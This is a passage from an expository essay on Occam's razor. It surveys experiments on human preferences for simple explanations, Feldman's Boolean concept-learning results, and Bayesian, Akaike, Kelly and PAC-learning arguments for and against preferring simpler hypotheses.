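A preference for fewer causes can compete with a preference for more. In *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019), participants answered questions about sick elves on a scale from −5, for one disease, to 5, for two. They favoured the elf with one disease when asked which kind they would be more likely to meet (average −2.19), but the elf with two when asked which would be more likely to develop both symptoms (average 1.41). Johnson and colleagues conclude that people use simplicity to judge how probable an explanation is before considering the evidence, and complexity to judge how well it fits that evidence.

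The second finding conflicts with that of Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, whose participants thought the single disease more likely to produce both symptoms. A further study reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to wording that implied different things about whether the symptoms occur independently. Suppose a disease produces each of its symptoms 80% of the time. Two diseases that act separately and cause one symptom each will produce both symptoms 64% of the time. A single disease will produce both 80% of the time if its symptoms always occur together, but 64% if they occur independently. People may therefore have been responding sensibly to different assumptions rather than following a fixed rule that more causes fit better.

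Johnson and colleagues also found that the preference for simplicity depends on the kind of system. When diseases always caused their symptoms, the average rating was −3.81. When diseases caused them only some of the time, it was between −3.00 and −2.48, even though the researchers had chosen the percentages so that both explanations fitted about equally well. In another study, participants preferred single causes more strongly for physical events, such as disturbances in ultraviolet waves, than for social ones, such as good teamwork in volleyball.

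The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes are arranged, so people don't apply one fixed penalty for each extra cause. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults in which the preference was strongest when the explanations covered two independent effects, weaker when one cause competed with two causes of a single effect, and reversed in a third arrangement.

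### Categories with short formulas

Description length may explain other human judgments better than the number of causes does. Feldman (2000) investigated why some categories are harder to learn than others in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*. Participants saw drawings of amoebas that differed in two-valued features, such as the size, shape and shading of their nuclei. They were shown which amoebas belonged to a species and which did not, and then classified them one at a time.

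Feldman measured a category's complexity by counting how many times its shortest formula mentions a feature, using only "and", "or" and "not". "Large and round, or large and not round" can be shortened to "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and round, or neither large nor round" can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4. Across 41 types of category and 215 participants, accuracy tended to fall as complexity rose. People also did better when the species they had to learn was the smaller group of amoebas. Together, these two factors explained about half the variation in accuracy.

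The most striking evidence came from six types of category that psychologists had studied since 1961. Type I is the easiest to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which are about equally hard, and then type VI. Feldman gives their complexities as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches this order.

However, two of these formulas are not the shortest. Finding the shortest formula can take an enormous amount of computation, so Feldman used approximate methods. With features a, b and c, type III is equivalent to "(c and not b) or (not c and not a)", which has a complexity of 4. Type IV contains everything with at most one of the features, or "(not a and (not b or not c)) or (not b and not c)", which has a complexity of 5. The correct values for types I to VI are therefore 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. They still correctly make type I the easiest and type VI the hardest, but they wrongly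 predict that types II and III are equally hard and that types III, IV and V differ. Feldman's longer formulas fit people's performance better, perhaps because people don't find the shortest formulas either.

Feldman concluded that the difficulty of a concept reflects its intrinsic mathematical complexity, not a peculiarly human bias. But the measure depends on which logical words we start with. Type VI contains the amoebas that have an even number of the three features. With "and", "or" and "not", its formula has a complexity of 10. If we add a word for "one or the other but not both", the complexity drops to 3, while type III stays at 4. A learner with that word built in should find type VI easier than type III, but people find type VI the hardest of all. So we can learn from the experiment about the operations that people find basic, as well as about logic.

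Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's finding an important result in a restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also accounted well for how people learn regular and irregular categories in two dimensions.

### Endress's objection

The psychologist Endress (2023), in *In defense of epicycles*, argues that formal complexity is generally unrelated to what people find easy to learn. For example, people notice symmetry in a figure more easily than they notice two identical shapes side by side, even though making the symmetrical figure takes an extra step, which is to reflect the shape after copying and moving it.

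In other examples, the same operation is easy to learn in one setting and hard in another. Animals readily learn to associate a taste with sickness, or a sound with pain, but have great difficulty associating a taste with pain or a sound with sickness. All four are associations between two events, so their formal complexity is the same. Seven-month-old babies can pick up the repetition in made-up words such as "ledidi" and "wijeje" and recognise it in new ones. Adults learn such patterns in vowels but fail to detect them in consonants. They also fail to learn sequences such as noun, noun, verb, although they can learn the same pattern with categories such as animals and clothes.

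Endress also suggests that people in Lombrozo's experiments may prefer a single disease because it ties two symptoms together in memory, which makes the explanation easier to remember. He says the same of the experiment in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, in which a patient has lost weight and feels tired. Poor appetite and insomnia could explain these symptoms separately, or depression could explain both the poor appetite and the insomnia. People preferred the second explanation, which has three causes instead of two but leaves only one of them unexplained. On Endress's account, depression helps people group the symptoms and their other causes.

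Far fewer students chose the single disease once they knew how many aliens had both of the others. Ease of memory doesn't by itself explain this change, because the single disease was as easy to remember as before. Endress could reply that people rely on ease of memory only when they lack better evidence, which would be close to Lombrozo's view that they rely on simplicity when probabilities are unclear.

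Endress objects to Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of human difficulty because it depends on the description language. Without a list of the operations built into human learners, we can't say which of two tasks is simpler for them. He therefore wants researchers to build their measures from those operations, even if this makes their theories more complicated.

Feldman's results are compatible with this proposal, because all of his participants could easily see the features he used and the logical operations suited them reasonably well. Endress's examples mostly compare one operation across settings that people and animals handle with different mental mechanisms. A measure that included these mechanisms could count reflection as a single step and assign repetition a lower complexity for vowels than for consonants.

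If we put an operation on the list whenever people find it easy, the claim that people find simple things easy becomes circular, because no result could contradict it. Researchers can avoid this by inferring the list from one group of tasks and using it to predict performance on others. Feldman's 41 types of category come closer to such a test than Endress's examples do, since a single set of operations had to account for them all, and that set left about half of the variation unexplained.

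### How much people agree

Human measures of simplicity overlap a good deal. Students in Lombrozo's study and online participants in Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's both favoured one disease over two, and Feldman's participants tended to find the same categories hard. This isn't surprising in people with similar senses and memories who have learned similar things.

But the agreement has limits. When two diseases were ten times as probable as one, Lombrozo's students split roughly 40 to 60, and such averages can hide people who judge differently. Students at an elite university and American adults online are also a narrow sample. Expertise changes what people find simple too. Endress points out that specialists in chess, birds and mathematics represent their subjects differently from laypeople, so a theory that seems simple to them can be unintelligible to everyone else.

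The claim that each mind has its own measure of complexity is therefore too strong if it means that people's measures have little in common. But human agreement doesn't make a measure independent of minds. Rats, unlike people, learn repetition patterns equally well in vowels and consonants, so a measure that suits people would be wrong for rats. Bennett's theory can accommodate both the agreement among people and the difference between species, because it ties a learner's vocabulary to its body, and members of one species have similar bodies.

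Nor does sharing a preference make it accurate, since many of Lombrozo's students chose the single disease even when the pair was more probable.

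## Whether simple explanations are more likely to be true

Lombrozo told her students how common each disease was. Scientists rarely have such numbers, and many treat simplicity itself as evidence of truth. Several arguments might justify this, but each depends on assumptions about the world or about how we measure simplicity.

### Counting causes

Suppose a house has no electricity and no water. The street may have collapsed and cut both the cable and the pipe, or there may be a power cut and, separately, a burst water main. If each of these three events has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on any given day, the probability of two independent failures is 1 in 1,000,000, and the collapse is 1,000 times as probable. But in a town with unreliable utilities, the power and the water might each fail independently on 1 day in 20. Both would then fail on 1 day in 400, which makes the two separate failures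 two and a half times as probable as the collapse.

The argument for fewer causes therefore holds only if the separate causes are not much more common than the single one. It also requires a way to count causes. We can count the collapse as one cause, or as three if we also list the broken cable and the broken pipe. If a collapse always breaks both, the two lists are equally probable.

Isaac Newton's first rule of reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, was to admit no more causes of natural things than are "both true and sufficient to explain their appearances". Probability theory supports leaving an unneeded cause out of an explanation (the razor of silence), because "A and B" can never be more probable than "A" alone. It doesn't support claiming that the cause is absent (the razor of denial). If B accompanies A nine times out of ten, "A and B" is nine times as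 probable as "A without B", although it includes more causes. The chemist Lavoisier used the razor of denial when he argued that if chemistry could do without phlogiston, a supposed substance released in burning, then phlogiston almost certainly didn't exist. He was right about phlogiston, but a substance can exist without being needed to explain anything chemists have seen so far.

Sober's lecture abstract *When is the simpler theory better?* names two settings in which parsimony bears on what the world is like. One is statistical model selection, and the other involves likelihoods, the probabilities that hypotheses give to the data. Suppose two students give the same wrong answers to ten exam questions, each with four wrong options. If they picked wrong options at random, the chance of a complete match is about one in a million, but if one copied from the other, a match is almost certain.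 A single source for both sets of answers is therefore a much better explanation.

But if 90% of the students who miss a question pick the same tempting option, two students working separately would match about one time in eight. So the case for copying depends on facts about the exam as well as the number of sources. Sober concludes more generally that parsimony is reasonable only given what we know about a particular subject. This would explain why scientists' attitudes to parsimony vary so much between fields. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, quotes the biologist Francis Crick's warning that the razor is useful in physics but "a very dangerous implement in biology".

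### Infinite lists of hypotheses

Another argument doesn't depend on facts about any particular subject. Suppose a learner spreads her probability over infinitely many hypotheses. The total can't exceed 1, so at most 1,000 of them can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. If we list them from shortest to longest, every hypothesis after some point must therefore have a probability below 1/1,000. The same holds for any smaller threshold, so sufficiently long hypotheses must be improbable.

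This is true, but the proof doesn't depend on the list running from short to long. Hypotheses far enough down any numbered list must be improbable, whether we order them by length, by age or at random. Gilboa and Samuelson note that if two such lists contain the same hypotheses, anything far enough down one is also far down the other. Probability must therefore eventually fall in the same direction whichever list we use.

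They needn't agree about any hypotheses that people actually compare. A learner could give a 1,000-bit hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and a 10-bit hypothesis a probability of one in a billion, as long as the probabilities eventually dwindle for longer hypotheses. Machine V's prior, which favoured a record of 1,000 coin tosses, also meets this condition. The argument shows that no prior can favour complexity without limit, but it doesn't show that the simpler of two given hypotheses is more probable.

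It also requires hypotheses that can be put in a numbered list. The straight lines y = a + bx can't be listed this way if a and b can be any real numbers, so statisticians usually compare whole families of curves.

### Averaging over parameters

Harold Jeffreys, a pioneer of Bayesian statistics, chose to give simpler families of laws a higher prior probability. He wrote each law as a differential equation and calculated a number k by adding its order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. The law's prior probability was then 2⁻ᵏ. This probability depends on the units of measurement. If an object moves at 3 feet per second, its law is ds/dt = 3 in feet but ds/dt = 1 in yards. Switching to yards lowers k by 2 and makes the same law four times as probable.

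Karl Popper raised the deeper objection that a straight line can't be more probable than a parabola. A line is a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so whenever "the law is a line" is true, "the law is a parabola" is also true. Jeffreys's defenders can reply by counting only curves with a non-zero squared term as parabolas. This removes the contradiction, but the laws of probability don't determine which of the two families should then get the higher probability.

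Later Bayesians hoped to avoid choosing. The astronomer William Jefferys (not to be confused with Harold Jeffreys) and the statistician James Berger, and separately the physicist David MacKay, argued that the ordinary rules of probability already contain a razor. To judge a model M with adjustable parameters, a Bayesian calculates the probability it gave to the data D:

P(D | M) = the average of P(D | M, parameter values), weighted by the prior over those values

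A flexible model can match many possible results, so it has to spread its probability thinly among them. Suppose a rigid model allows 10 results and a flexible one allows 1,000, including those 10, and that each model's results are equally probable. If one of the 10 occurs, its probability was 1/10 under the rigid model and 1/1,000 under the flexible one. The evidence favours the rigid model by a factor of 100, even though both models fit the result.

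Fowlie works through Jeffreys's example of a falling object, comparing two models of the distance fallen. The first is quadratic, s = ut + ½at², and the second adds a term ct³. In the second model, the prior distribution for c is a bell curve centred on zero with a width of 50 metres per second cubed. Fowlie then asks how much better the quadratic model predicted each of four measurements, taken in turn.

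| Measurement | Factor in favour of the quadratic model |
|---|---|
| First | 1.2 |
| Second | 2.9 |
| Third | about 18 |
| Fourth | about 2 |
| All four together | about 120 |

Most of the advantage comes from the third measurement. The first two measurements have largely fixed the quadratic model's two parameters, so it predicts a narrow range of values for the third. The cubic model still has a parameter that the data haven't fixed, so it predicts a wide range.

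The factor of 120 depends on the width of 50. Doubling that width would roughly double the factor, even with the same measurements and equations. If the width is far below 1, the cubic and quadratic models make almost identical predictions, and the data favour neither. Fowlie says that the right width depends on what the extra term stands for. A physicist who suspects that gravity changes slightly over time should expect c to be tiny, but someone dropping a fluttering sheet of paper should expect it to be larger. The automatic razor therefore penalises predictions that turned out to be needlessly broad, which an extra parameter need not cause.

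Spreading probability evenly also depends on how the possibilities are described. Someone who knows only that a square's side is between 0 and 10 centimetres could spread probability evenly over the side length or over the area. The chance that the side is under 5 centimetres is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

The argument also depends on how probable each model is assumed to be before seeing the data. The quadratic model is the cubic one with c set to exactly zero, so starting with even odds between them gives half the total probability to that single value, while all the other values share the rest. The philosophers Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, object that Bayesian arguments of this kind are circular because they assume that simple possibilities are initially more probable. A learner who starts with a bias towards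 complex possibilities can reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

A Bayesian can answer that physicists sometimes have good reasons to take seriously the possibility that the extra term is zero, for instance because an established theory forbids it. But then those reasons, rather than its simplicity, support the simpler law. Fowlie accepts that prior odds can also favour the more complex law, and quotes the statistician Radford Neal's view that Bayesians needn't worry about the razor, since it applies automatically wherever it is valid.

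### Predicting well with a false theory

Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, defend simplicity as a guide to accurate prediction. They rely on a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. When measurements contain random errors, a curve that follows the data closely also follows the errors, which will be different next time. On average, and under certain mathematical conditions, the best-fitting curve from a family with k adjustable parameters overstates its future fit by about k units of log-likelihood. Akaike's criterion subtracts this excess. It recommends the family with the highest value of

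(log L)/n − k/n

where L is the probability that the family's best curve gives to the data and n is the number of data points. An extra parameter is worth having only if it raises log L by more than 1.

The argument does not depend on whether nature is simple. Suppose an object's true path is a very flat parabola. With only a few rough measurements, the error in estimating the bend may be larger than the bend itself. A straight line will then predict better than the best-fitting parabola, even for someone who knows that the path is curved. Not having to assume simplicity makes the argument strong, but it also means that the model that predicts best may not be the true one. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) defends another justification, based on guarantees for hypothesis classes, that also doesn't assume the truth is simple.

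The Bayesian information criterion, a popular alternative to Akaike's criterion, subtracts k(log n)/2n instead of k/n. An extra parameter must then raise log L by more than 2.3 with 100 data points, and by more than 4.6 with 10,000, to improve the score. Forster and Sober reconcile the two by saying that Akaike's criterion is for making accurate predictions and the Bayesian one is for finding theories that are probably true, so the right penalty for complexity depends on what the theory is for.

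Kelly and Mayo-Wilson see two further limits to the argument. It requires random errors, yet the razor seems just as compelling when there are none, as in Sally's record of buses. And a formula that predicts accurately may stop doing so when we intervene. For example, the number of ashtrays may predict cancer rates very well until a government bans ashtrays.

Akaike's criterion also measures flexibility by counting parameters, so the waves y = a sin bx count as no more flexible than straight lines. The criterion compares families of curves, which we must choose before looking at the data. Otherwise, someone could draw a curve through every point and call it a family of one, with no adjustable parameters and a perfect fit.

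### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson defend Occam's razor as the most direct route to the truth, even if the truth is complex. They consider questions where signs of complexity may take any length of time to appear but stay known once discovered. In curve fitting, for example, data that rule out every straight line might turn up tomorrow or in a century. They measure efficiency mainly by counting retractions, the times a scientist gives up an answer.

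Suppose the data so far lie close to a line, but a scientist concludes that the curve is a parabola. Her method must eventually find the truth, so if the data keep looking straight for long enough, she has to switch to "line". If a slight bend then appears, she has to switch back. She has now made two retractions to reach the parabola, while a colleague who began with "line" would have made one. In general, if the truth is n steps up the scale of complexity, a scientist who follows Occam's razor needs at most n retractions, while one who skips ahead to it risks n + 1.

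The theorem assumes that each theory implies its own set of discoverable effects, and it excludes some questions with an irregular structure. It covers methods that are certain to reach the truth eventually and never give an answer that the data have refuted. Among these methods, the efficient ones are exactly those that name a theory only when it is the single simplest one left, and keep it for as long as it remains so. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson extend the result to scientists who choose theories partly at random, and find that randomising doesn't help.

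The comparison concerns the worst case at each level of complexity. A scientist who guesses "parabola" may be lucky, see the bend the next day and never change her mind. We couldn't call this unlikely without using probabilities, which the theorem was meant to avoid.

Complexity here depends on the question, not on the words used to answer it. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, illustrates this with emeralds. Suppose either all emeralds are green, or newly examined ones are blue from some unknown date onwards. Someone who begins with "all green" changes her mind at most once, when a blue emerald appears. Someone who begins with "blue from 2050" may have to switch to "all green" if emeralds are still green after 2050, and then switch again if blue ones appear later. Restating both hypotheses in terms of "grue" and "bleen" doesn't change how many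 switches each person may have to make.

But it does matter which possibilities we allow. Suppose that emeralds either follow the pattern "green before 2050 and blue afterwards" forever, or follow it until some unknown date and then show the opposite colour. "All green" is included as the case where the reversal comes in 2050. Someone who begins with "blue from 2050" changes her mind at most once, while someone who begins with "all green" may have to change hers twice. The theorem no longer supports starting with "all green", so the choice of possibilities already determines how simplicity is measured.

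Fitzpatrick's main objection is that the theorem gives us no reason to trust a theory's predictions. Engineers rely on aerodynamics to judge whether an aircraft is safe to fly, and knowing that they reached their theory by the method with the fewest possible reversals doesn't help them make that judgment. Kelly replies that a scientist who never commits to her chosen theory may never settle on the truth, so efficiency gives her a reason to believe it. But a reason to adopt a theory as part of a long inquiry doesn't justify expecting a particular aircraft to fly safely.

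The online notebook *Occam's Razor* expresses sympathy for Kelly's approach, partly because experience seems to contradict the idea that the truth is simple. But it describes some of the definitions behind the theorems, including those of "complexity" and "faster", as not yet compelling.

### Whether the order matters

In Gilboa and Samuelson's basic model, a learner who doesn't rank hypotheses predicts no better than chance, even with unlimited memory and computing power. She has already found every hypothesis that fits the data, but these hypotheses disagree about what comes next.

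Gilboa and Samuelson show that a learner who doesn't rank hypotheses can fail even if she keeps each one for as long as it works. Suppose a bus never runs, and each hypothesis she tries predicts exactly one bus, at some future date. She keeps each hypothesis until its bus fails to appear, then picks another of the same sort. If half of her picks predict a bus in the next period, a quarter in the period after that, and so on, she is right only half the time. Keeping hypotheses that work is enough if, whenever she picks, every surviving hypothesis has some chance of selection, in proportion to a fixed set of weights, because she will then eventually pick the true one and keep it.

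Random errors make a ranking of theories even more important. Suppose the true theory is right 90% of the time. There are so many other theories that some will always have a perfect record by luck. A learner who insists on the best fit will reject the true theory and may be left guessing. She should accept any theory whose record is no more than slightly below 90%, then choose the highest-ranked of those.

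The learner must also require a theory's record to have stayed good over a long period. Otherwise she could keep cycling through a group of bad theories, each wrong whenever she uses it but right often enough in between to restore its record. In Gilboa and Samuelson's example, she ends up agreeing with the data only 10% of the time. With both precautions, her success rate can come as close to 90% as she likes.

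These results hold for any ranking that places only finitely many theories above each one, but in the short run the choice of ranking matters a great deal. If there are no random errors and a learner always uses her highest-ranked surviving theory, each mistake eliminates at least one theory, so she makes at most as many mistakes as there are theories ranked above the truth. If a thousand theories rank above it, she may make a thousand mistakes. A learner who ranks theories by simplicity still needs a separate reason to think the truth is near the top.

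Lu (2026), in *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*, proves a more general result that also covers hypotheses too numerous to list. A learner sees examples in any order and answers yes or no to each, where the correct answers follow a fixed but unknown rule. She can guarantee finitely many mistakes on every sequence exactly when there is a suitable ranking of finite sets of observations, rather than of hypotheses. The learner finds the earliest-ranked subset of the observations she has seen and makes the predictions that go with it. Each mistake moves her to an earlier-ranked subset, and the ranking allows only finitely many such moves under any one true rule.

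Lu also proves the converse by constructing such a ranking from the mistakes of any successful learner. Every successful learner in this setting therefore has a matching ranking, even one who prefers complicated hypotheses, so the existence of a ranking is not evidence for simplicity.

### Standards shaped by evolution

If success in the short run requires a ranking that puts true hypotheses early, people may have inherited one. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that natural selection had made our sense of similarity match the world, since creatures that consistently generalised in the wrong way tended to die before they could reproduce. Natural selection could have shaped our standards of simplicity in the same way, much as Bennett thinks evolution has shaped our vocabularies.

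The argument's premises are that our standards of simplicity are partly inherited and that standards which led to true predictions helped our ancestors survive. Both are plausible for food, weather and predators, but less so for particle physics, where true predictions would have made no difference to our ancestors' survival.

The circularity objection is that we know about evolution only through science, which already relies on the standards in question. Suppose one tribe is disposed to expect ripe fruit to keep its present colour forever, and another, as in the grue problem, is disposed to expect the colour to change in 2050. Until 2050 they eat the same fruit and have the same number of children, so selection can't have favoured either. To conclude that evolution gave us the right disposition for the future, we have to assume that what worked in the past will go on working.

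Quine knew of this objection but wasn't troubled by it. He thought philosophy was part of science and couldn't justify science from outside, so he saw no harm in using biology to explain why induction works. The explanation may well be correct, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts the standards themselves.

### Simplicity as a basic principle

In *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, the philosopher Chen (2022) thinks we should stop looking for a deeper justification. His principle is that, other things being equal, simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. The principle is about laws rather than truths in general, so he avoids Popper's problem with lines and parabolas.

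For example, take Einstein's equation for gravity, and a clumsy rival that allows everything the equation allows plus a few random extra universes. Whenever the equation is true, the rival is true as well, so the rival is at least as likely to be true. But it can be true without being a law. Chen can therefore say that the equation is more likely to be the law, and the probabilities remain consistent:

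P(rival is a law) < P(equation is a law) ≤ P(equation is true) ≤ P(rival is true)

Chen wants the principle for cases that no evidence can decide. Ordinary electromagnetic theory says that there are charged particles and an electromagnetic field, both of which obey short laws. A rival theory says that there are only particles, and adds an enormous law listing the strength the field would have had at every place and time. The particles move in the same way under both theories. Chen points out that Akaike's criterion can't be used to choose between them, because it compares theories that make different predictions. Kelly's theorem can't be used either, since no method is certain to find the truth when the data never distinguish the theories.

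Physicists prefer the first theory, and Chen's principle explains why by measuring the simplicity of the laws. But if we count kinds of things instead, the second theory is simpler, because it has no field. Chen accepts that no single measure is enough, and proposes a vague overall judgment based on the number of parameters, the length of the axioms and the unity of the concepts. He thinks it is enough for people to agree about the clear cases. To deal with grue-like laws, he adds that laws stated in less natural terms are also less likely, so he still needs something like Lewis's natural properties.

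Chen treats the principle as basic, writing in *Laws of Physics* (2023) that it "is not justified by anything else". The case starts from David Hume, who argued that nobody can justify induction without relying on induction. Science is impossible without induction, so we have to assume something, and Chen thinks the simplicity of laws is the best candidate. Someone who expects simple laws will expect them to hold everywhere, or to vary by a simple rule, and can then learn from experience.

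This avoids reasoning in a circle, but only by assuming what the other arguments tried to prove. Our need for a principle doesn't make it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this type of defence can be hard to tell from no defence at all. Chen replies that we already accept other principles without proof, such as that our senses don't constantly deceive us. The comparison is fair, but people agree much more about what it means to trust their senses than about what makes a law simple.

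### Decisions without a single hypothesis

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) writes that he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, however simplicity is defined. He also doubts that choosing one hypothesis leads to good decisions. Scientists who invoke the razor usually assume they must choose one of the hypotheses that fit the data. Manski would rather keep them all, report the range of outcomes they predict, and choose a policy based on that range.

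Suppose two hypotheses fit everything a doctor knows about a patient. The simpler one is that a growth is harmless, and the other is that it is dangerous. Treatment would cause 10 days of illness in either case. Waiting would cause none if the growth is harmless and 100 if it is dangerous. Even if the simpler hypothesis has a probability of 70%, waiting causes 30 days of illness on average, against 10 for treatment. Waiting is also worse in the worst case. A doctor who adopted the simpler hypothesis and ignored the other would wrongly choose to wait, even though her hypothesis was more likely to be true.

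Manski's proposal works best when the range is narrow enough to be useful. If Sally kept every fraction that matched her six periods, she could say only that the next bus might or might not run. Manski narrows the range by combining the data with well-supported assumptions. Choosing those assumptions again requires more than the data, but a decision-maker who states them openly can see how much of her conclusion depends on them.

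## Whether learning theory justifies preferring simplicity

Manski's decision-makers need assumptions to narrow the range of hypotheses before the data can guide them. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when rules learned from examples will work on new cases, can measure how much narrowing a learner needs. Some computer scientists have presented its results as a justification of Occam's razor.

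### Past mistakes and future ones

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of predicting whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. A shopper has tasted a sample of mangoes from the market. She can plot each mango as a point in a square, with colour along one side and softness along the other. A hypothesis specifies the region of the square where she should expect good mangoes.

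A hypothesis's training error is the share of the tasted mangoes that it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it will be wrong about a new mango. The shopper can calculate only the training error, but she wants the true error to be low.

The theory assumes that the old mangoes and the new ones are independent random draws from the same source. This is a substantial assumption about the world, and it leaves out the problem of grue. If the date of examination matters, emeralds first examined after t don't come from the same source as those examined earlier, so the theory guarantees nothing about their colour.

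If a hypothesis is chosen in advance, its training error on a large sample is usually close to its true error. But the shopper chooses her hypothesis after tasting, because it fits. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads. Similarly, a large enough class of worthless hypotheses will probably contain one that fits by luck. The shopper therefore needs to taste enough mangoes that the training error is close to the true error for every hypothesis in her class at once. This condition is called uniform convergence.

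### The arithmetic of a small class

Suppose the class H is finite and contains a perfect hypothesis, and the learner picks any hypothesis that fits all m of her examples. A hypothesis with a true error above ε fits one example with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that even one of them fits everything is below |H| × e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

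m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose she wants a 95% chance of picking a hypothesis that is right about at least 95% of new cases, so that ε and δ are both 0.05. By this bound, she needs 338 examples if the class has 2²⁰ hypotheses, or about a million, and 2,833 if it has 2²⁰⁰.

In any binary language, fewer than 2²⁰ hypotheses have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. A learner who considers only those needs 338 examples, while one who considers all hypotheses shorter than 200 bits needs over eight times as many. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, state the principle that a short hypothesis that fits the observed labels is unlikely to generalise poorly.

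But the calculation uses only the number of hypotheses, so any set of 2²⁰ gives the same result, even if each hypothesis takes a million bits to describe. In a 1978 passage quoted in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote that he would have got identical results from an arbitrary set with the same number of hypotheses.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives an extreme example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He lists all possible rules in order and keeps only those whose position is p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 200 examples, this leaves 46 rules, most of them too long for any computer to store. Yet the chance that any of them with a true error of 5% or more fits all the examples is below 0.2%.

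"Rule number p^(p^p)" is a short description, as a defender of the razor could point out, but the hypotheses in any small class can be given short descriptions in the same way. A learner who fixes a list of 2²⁰ hypotheses in advance can number them, which gives each a 20-bit name. The bound therefore favours hypotheses that are short in whatever language the learner chose before seeing the data, and language relativity means that almost any hypothesis could be one of them.

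### Occam algorithms and their opposites

Finding the shortest hypothesis that fits can take an impractical amount of computing. In 1987 the computer scientists Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed that a learner can manage without it. They defined an Occam algorithm as a fast method that finds a hypothesis that fits all m examples and has a length of at most

ℓᶜ × mᵅ

bits. Here ℓ is the length of the true hypothesis, c is at least 1, and α is at least 0 but less than 1. The permitted length can grow with the data, but only more slowly than the data. They proved that if a class has an Occam algorithm, the number of examples needed to learn it stays manageable as ℓ grows and as the learner demands more accuracy.

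For example, suppose the true hypothesis takes 20 bits, with c = 1 and α = 1/2. The algorithm may then return a hypothesis of up to 20√m bits. Applying the earlier bound to the number of such hypotheses shows that about 77,000 examples are enough, at which point the hypothesis may be up to about 5,550 bits long. This is far more than 338 examples, but the learner no longer has to find the shortest description. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* (Li, Tromp and Vitányi, 2003) summarises the theorem as saying that compression is sufficient for learning. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* calls it a formal justification of the Occam principle, "albeit in a restricted setting".

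The philosopher Daniel Herrmann disagrees in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the name for guarantees of this kind, in which δ corresponds to "probably" and ε to "approximately". Herrmann proves a matching theorem for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which keeps the same number of hypotheses but chooses the most complex ones, and needs no more examples than the original. If the first theorem justified a preference for simplicity, the second would justify a preference for complexity. Neither does, according to Herrmann, because both algorithms also need a guarantee that the hypotheses they keep include one close enough to the truth, and their success depends mostly on this unstated assumption.

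Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that an Occam algorithm needs no such extra assumption. The length it permits is always at least ℓ, so its search always includes the true hypothesis. A learner who doesn't know ℓ can start with the shortest descriptions and raise the limit until it reaches ℓ. She can't start with the longest, because a hypothesis can have infinitely many descriptions and so no longest one.

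Even with a finite number of hypotheses, starting with the complex ones makes the bound on the number of examples large. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules that give a yes-or-no verdict on every combination. A learner who knows only that the true rule takes at least 20 bits to describe must keep nearly all of them. The bound is then 14,256 examples, although there are only 1,024 different cases.

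So the two algorithms differ in how much computation they need, because short descriptions are scarce and searching them first is quick. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that this gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They say the learner could order her search by any other whole-number measure with a lowest value. They classify the 1987 paper's remarks about the razor as "decorative prose", meant to interest readers rather than to support a philosophical claim. Shalizi sympathises with much of their reply but thinks it is unfair to call Anti-Occam algorithms ill-defined for depending on the language of description, since Occam algorithms depend on it too.

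Herrmann also complained that the theorem doesn't prove the more interesting direction, that learning requires an Occam algorithm. Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) extends it. The converse covers classes in which any hypothesis combined with a list of exceptions is also a hypothesis. If some fast method learns such a class, then so does some Occam algorithm. So for these classes, compression is possible wherever efficient learning is, but the result doesn't show that the Occam algorithm learns better than the other method.

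Keeping a class small can also make learning harder to compute. For example, a rule might classify an example as positive if it meets every condition in at least one of three lists. No known fast method always finds a rule of this form that fits the data. But we can rewrite every such rule as a set of requirements, each satisfied by any one of up to three conditions. Rules of that form are easy to fit, because the learner can start with every possible requirement and delete those that a positive example fails to meet. With 20 yes-or-no features, moving to this larger class raises the bound from about 1,400 examples to about 138,000, so the learner saves computing time but needs much more data.

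### Counting patterns instead of hypotheses

If the shopper separates good mangoes from bad with a straight line, she has infinitely many lines to choose from, so the bound for finite classes is useless. But many of those lines classify her sample the same way. The relevant quantity is the class's capacity, which is the number of different ways the class can label her sample.

The usual measure of capacity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the class produces every possible pattern of labels on them. If there is no largest number, the dimension is infinite.

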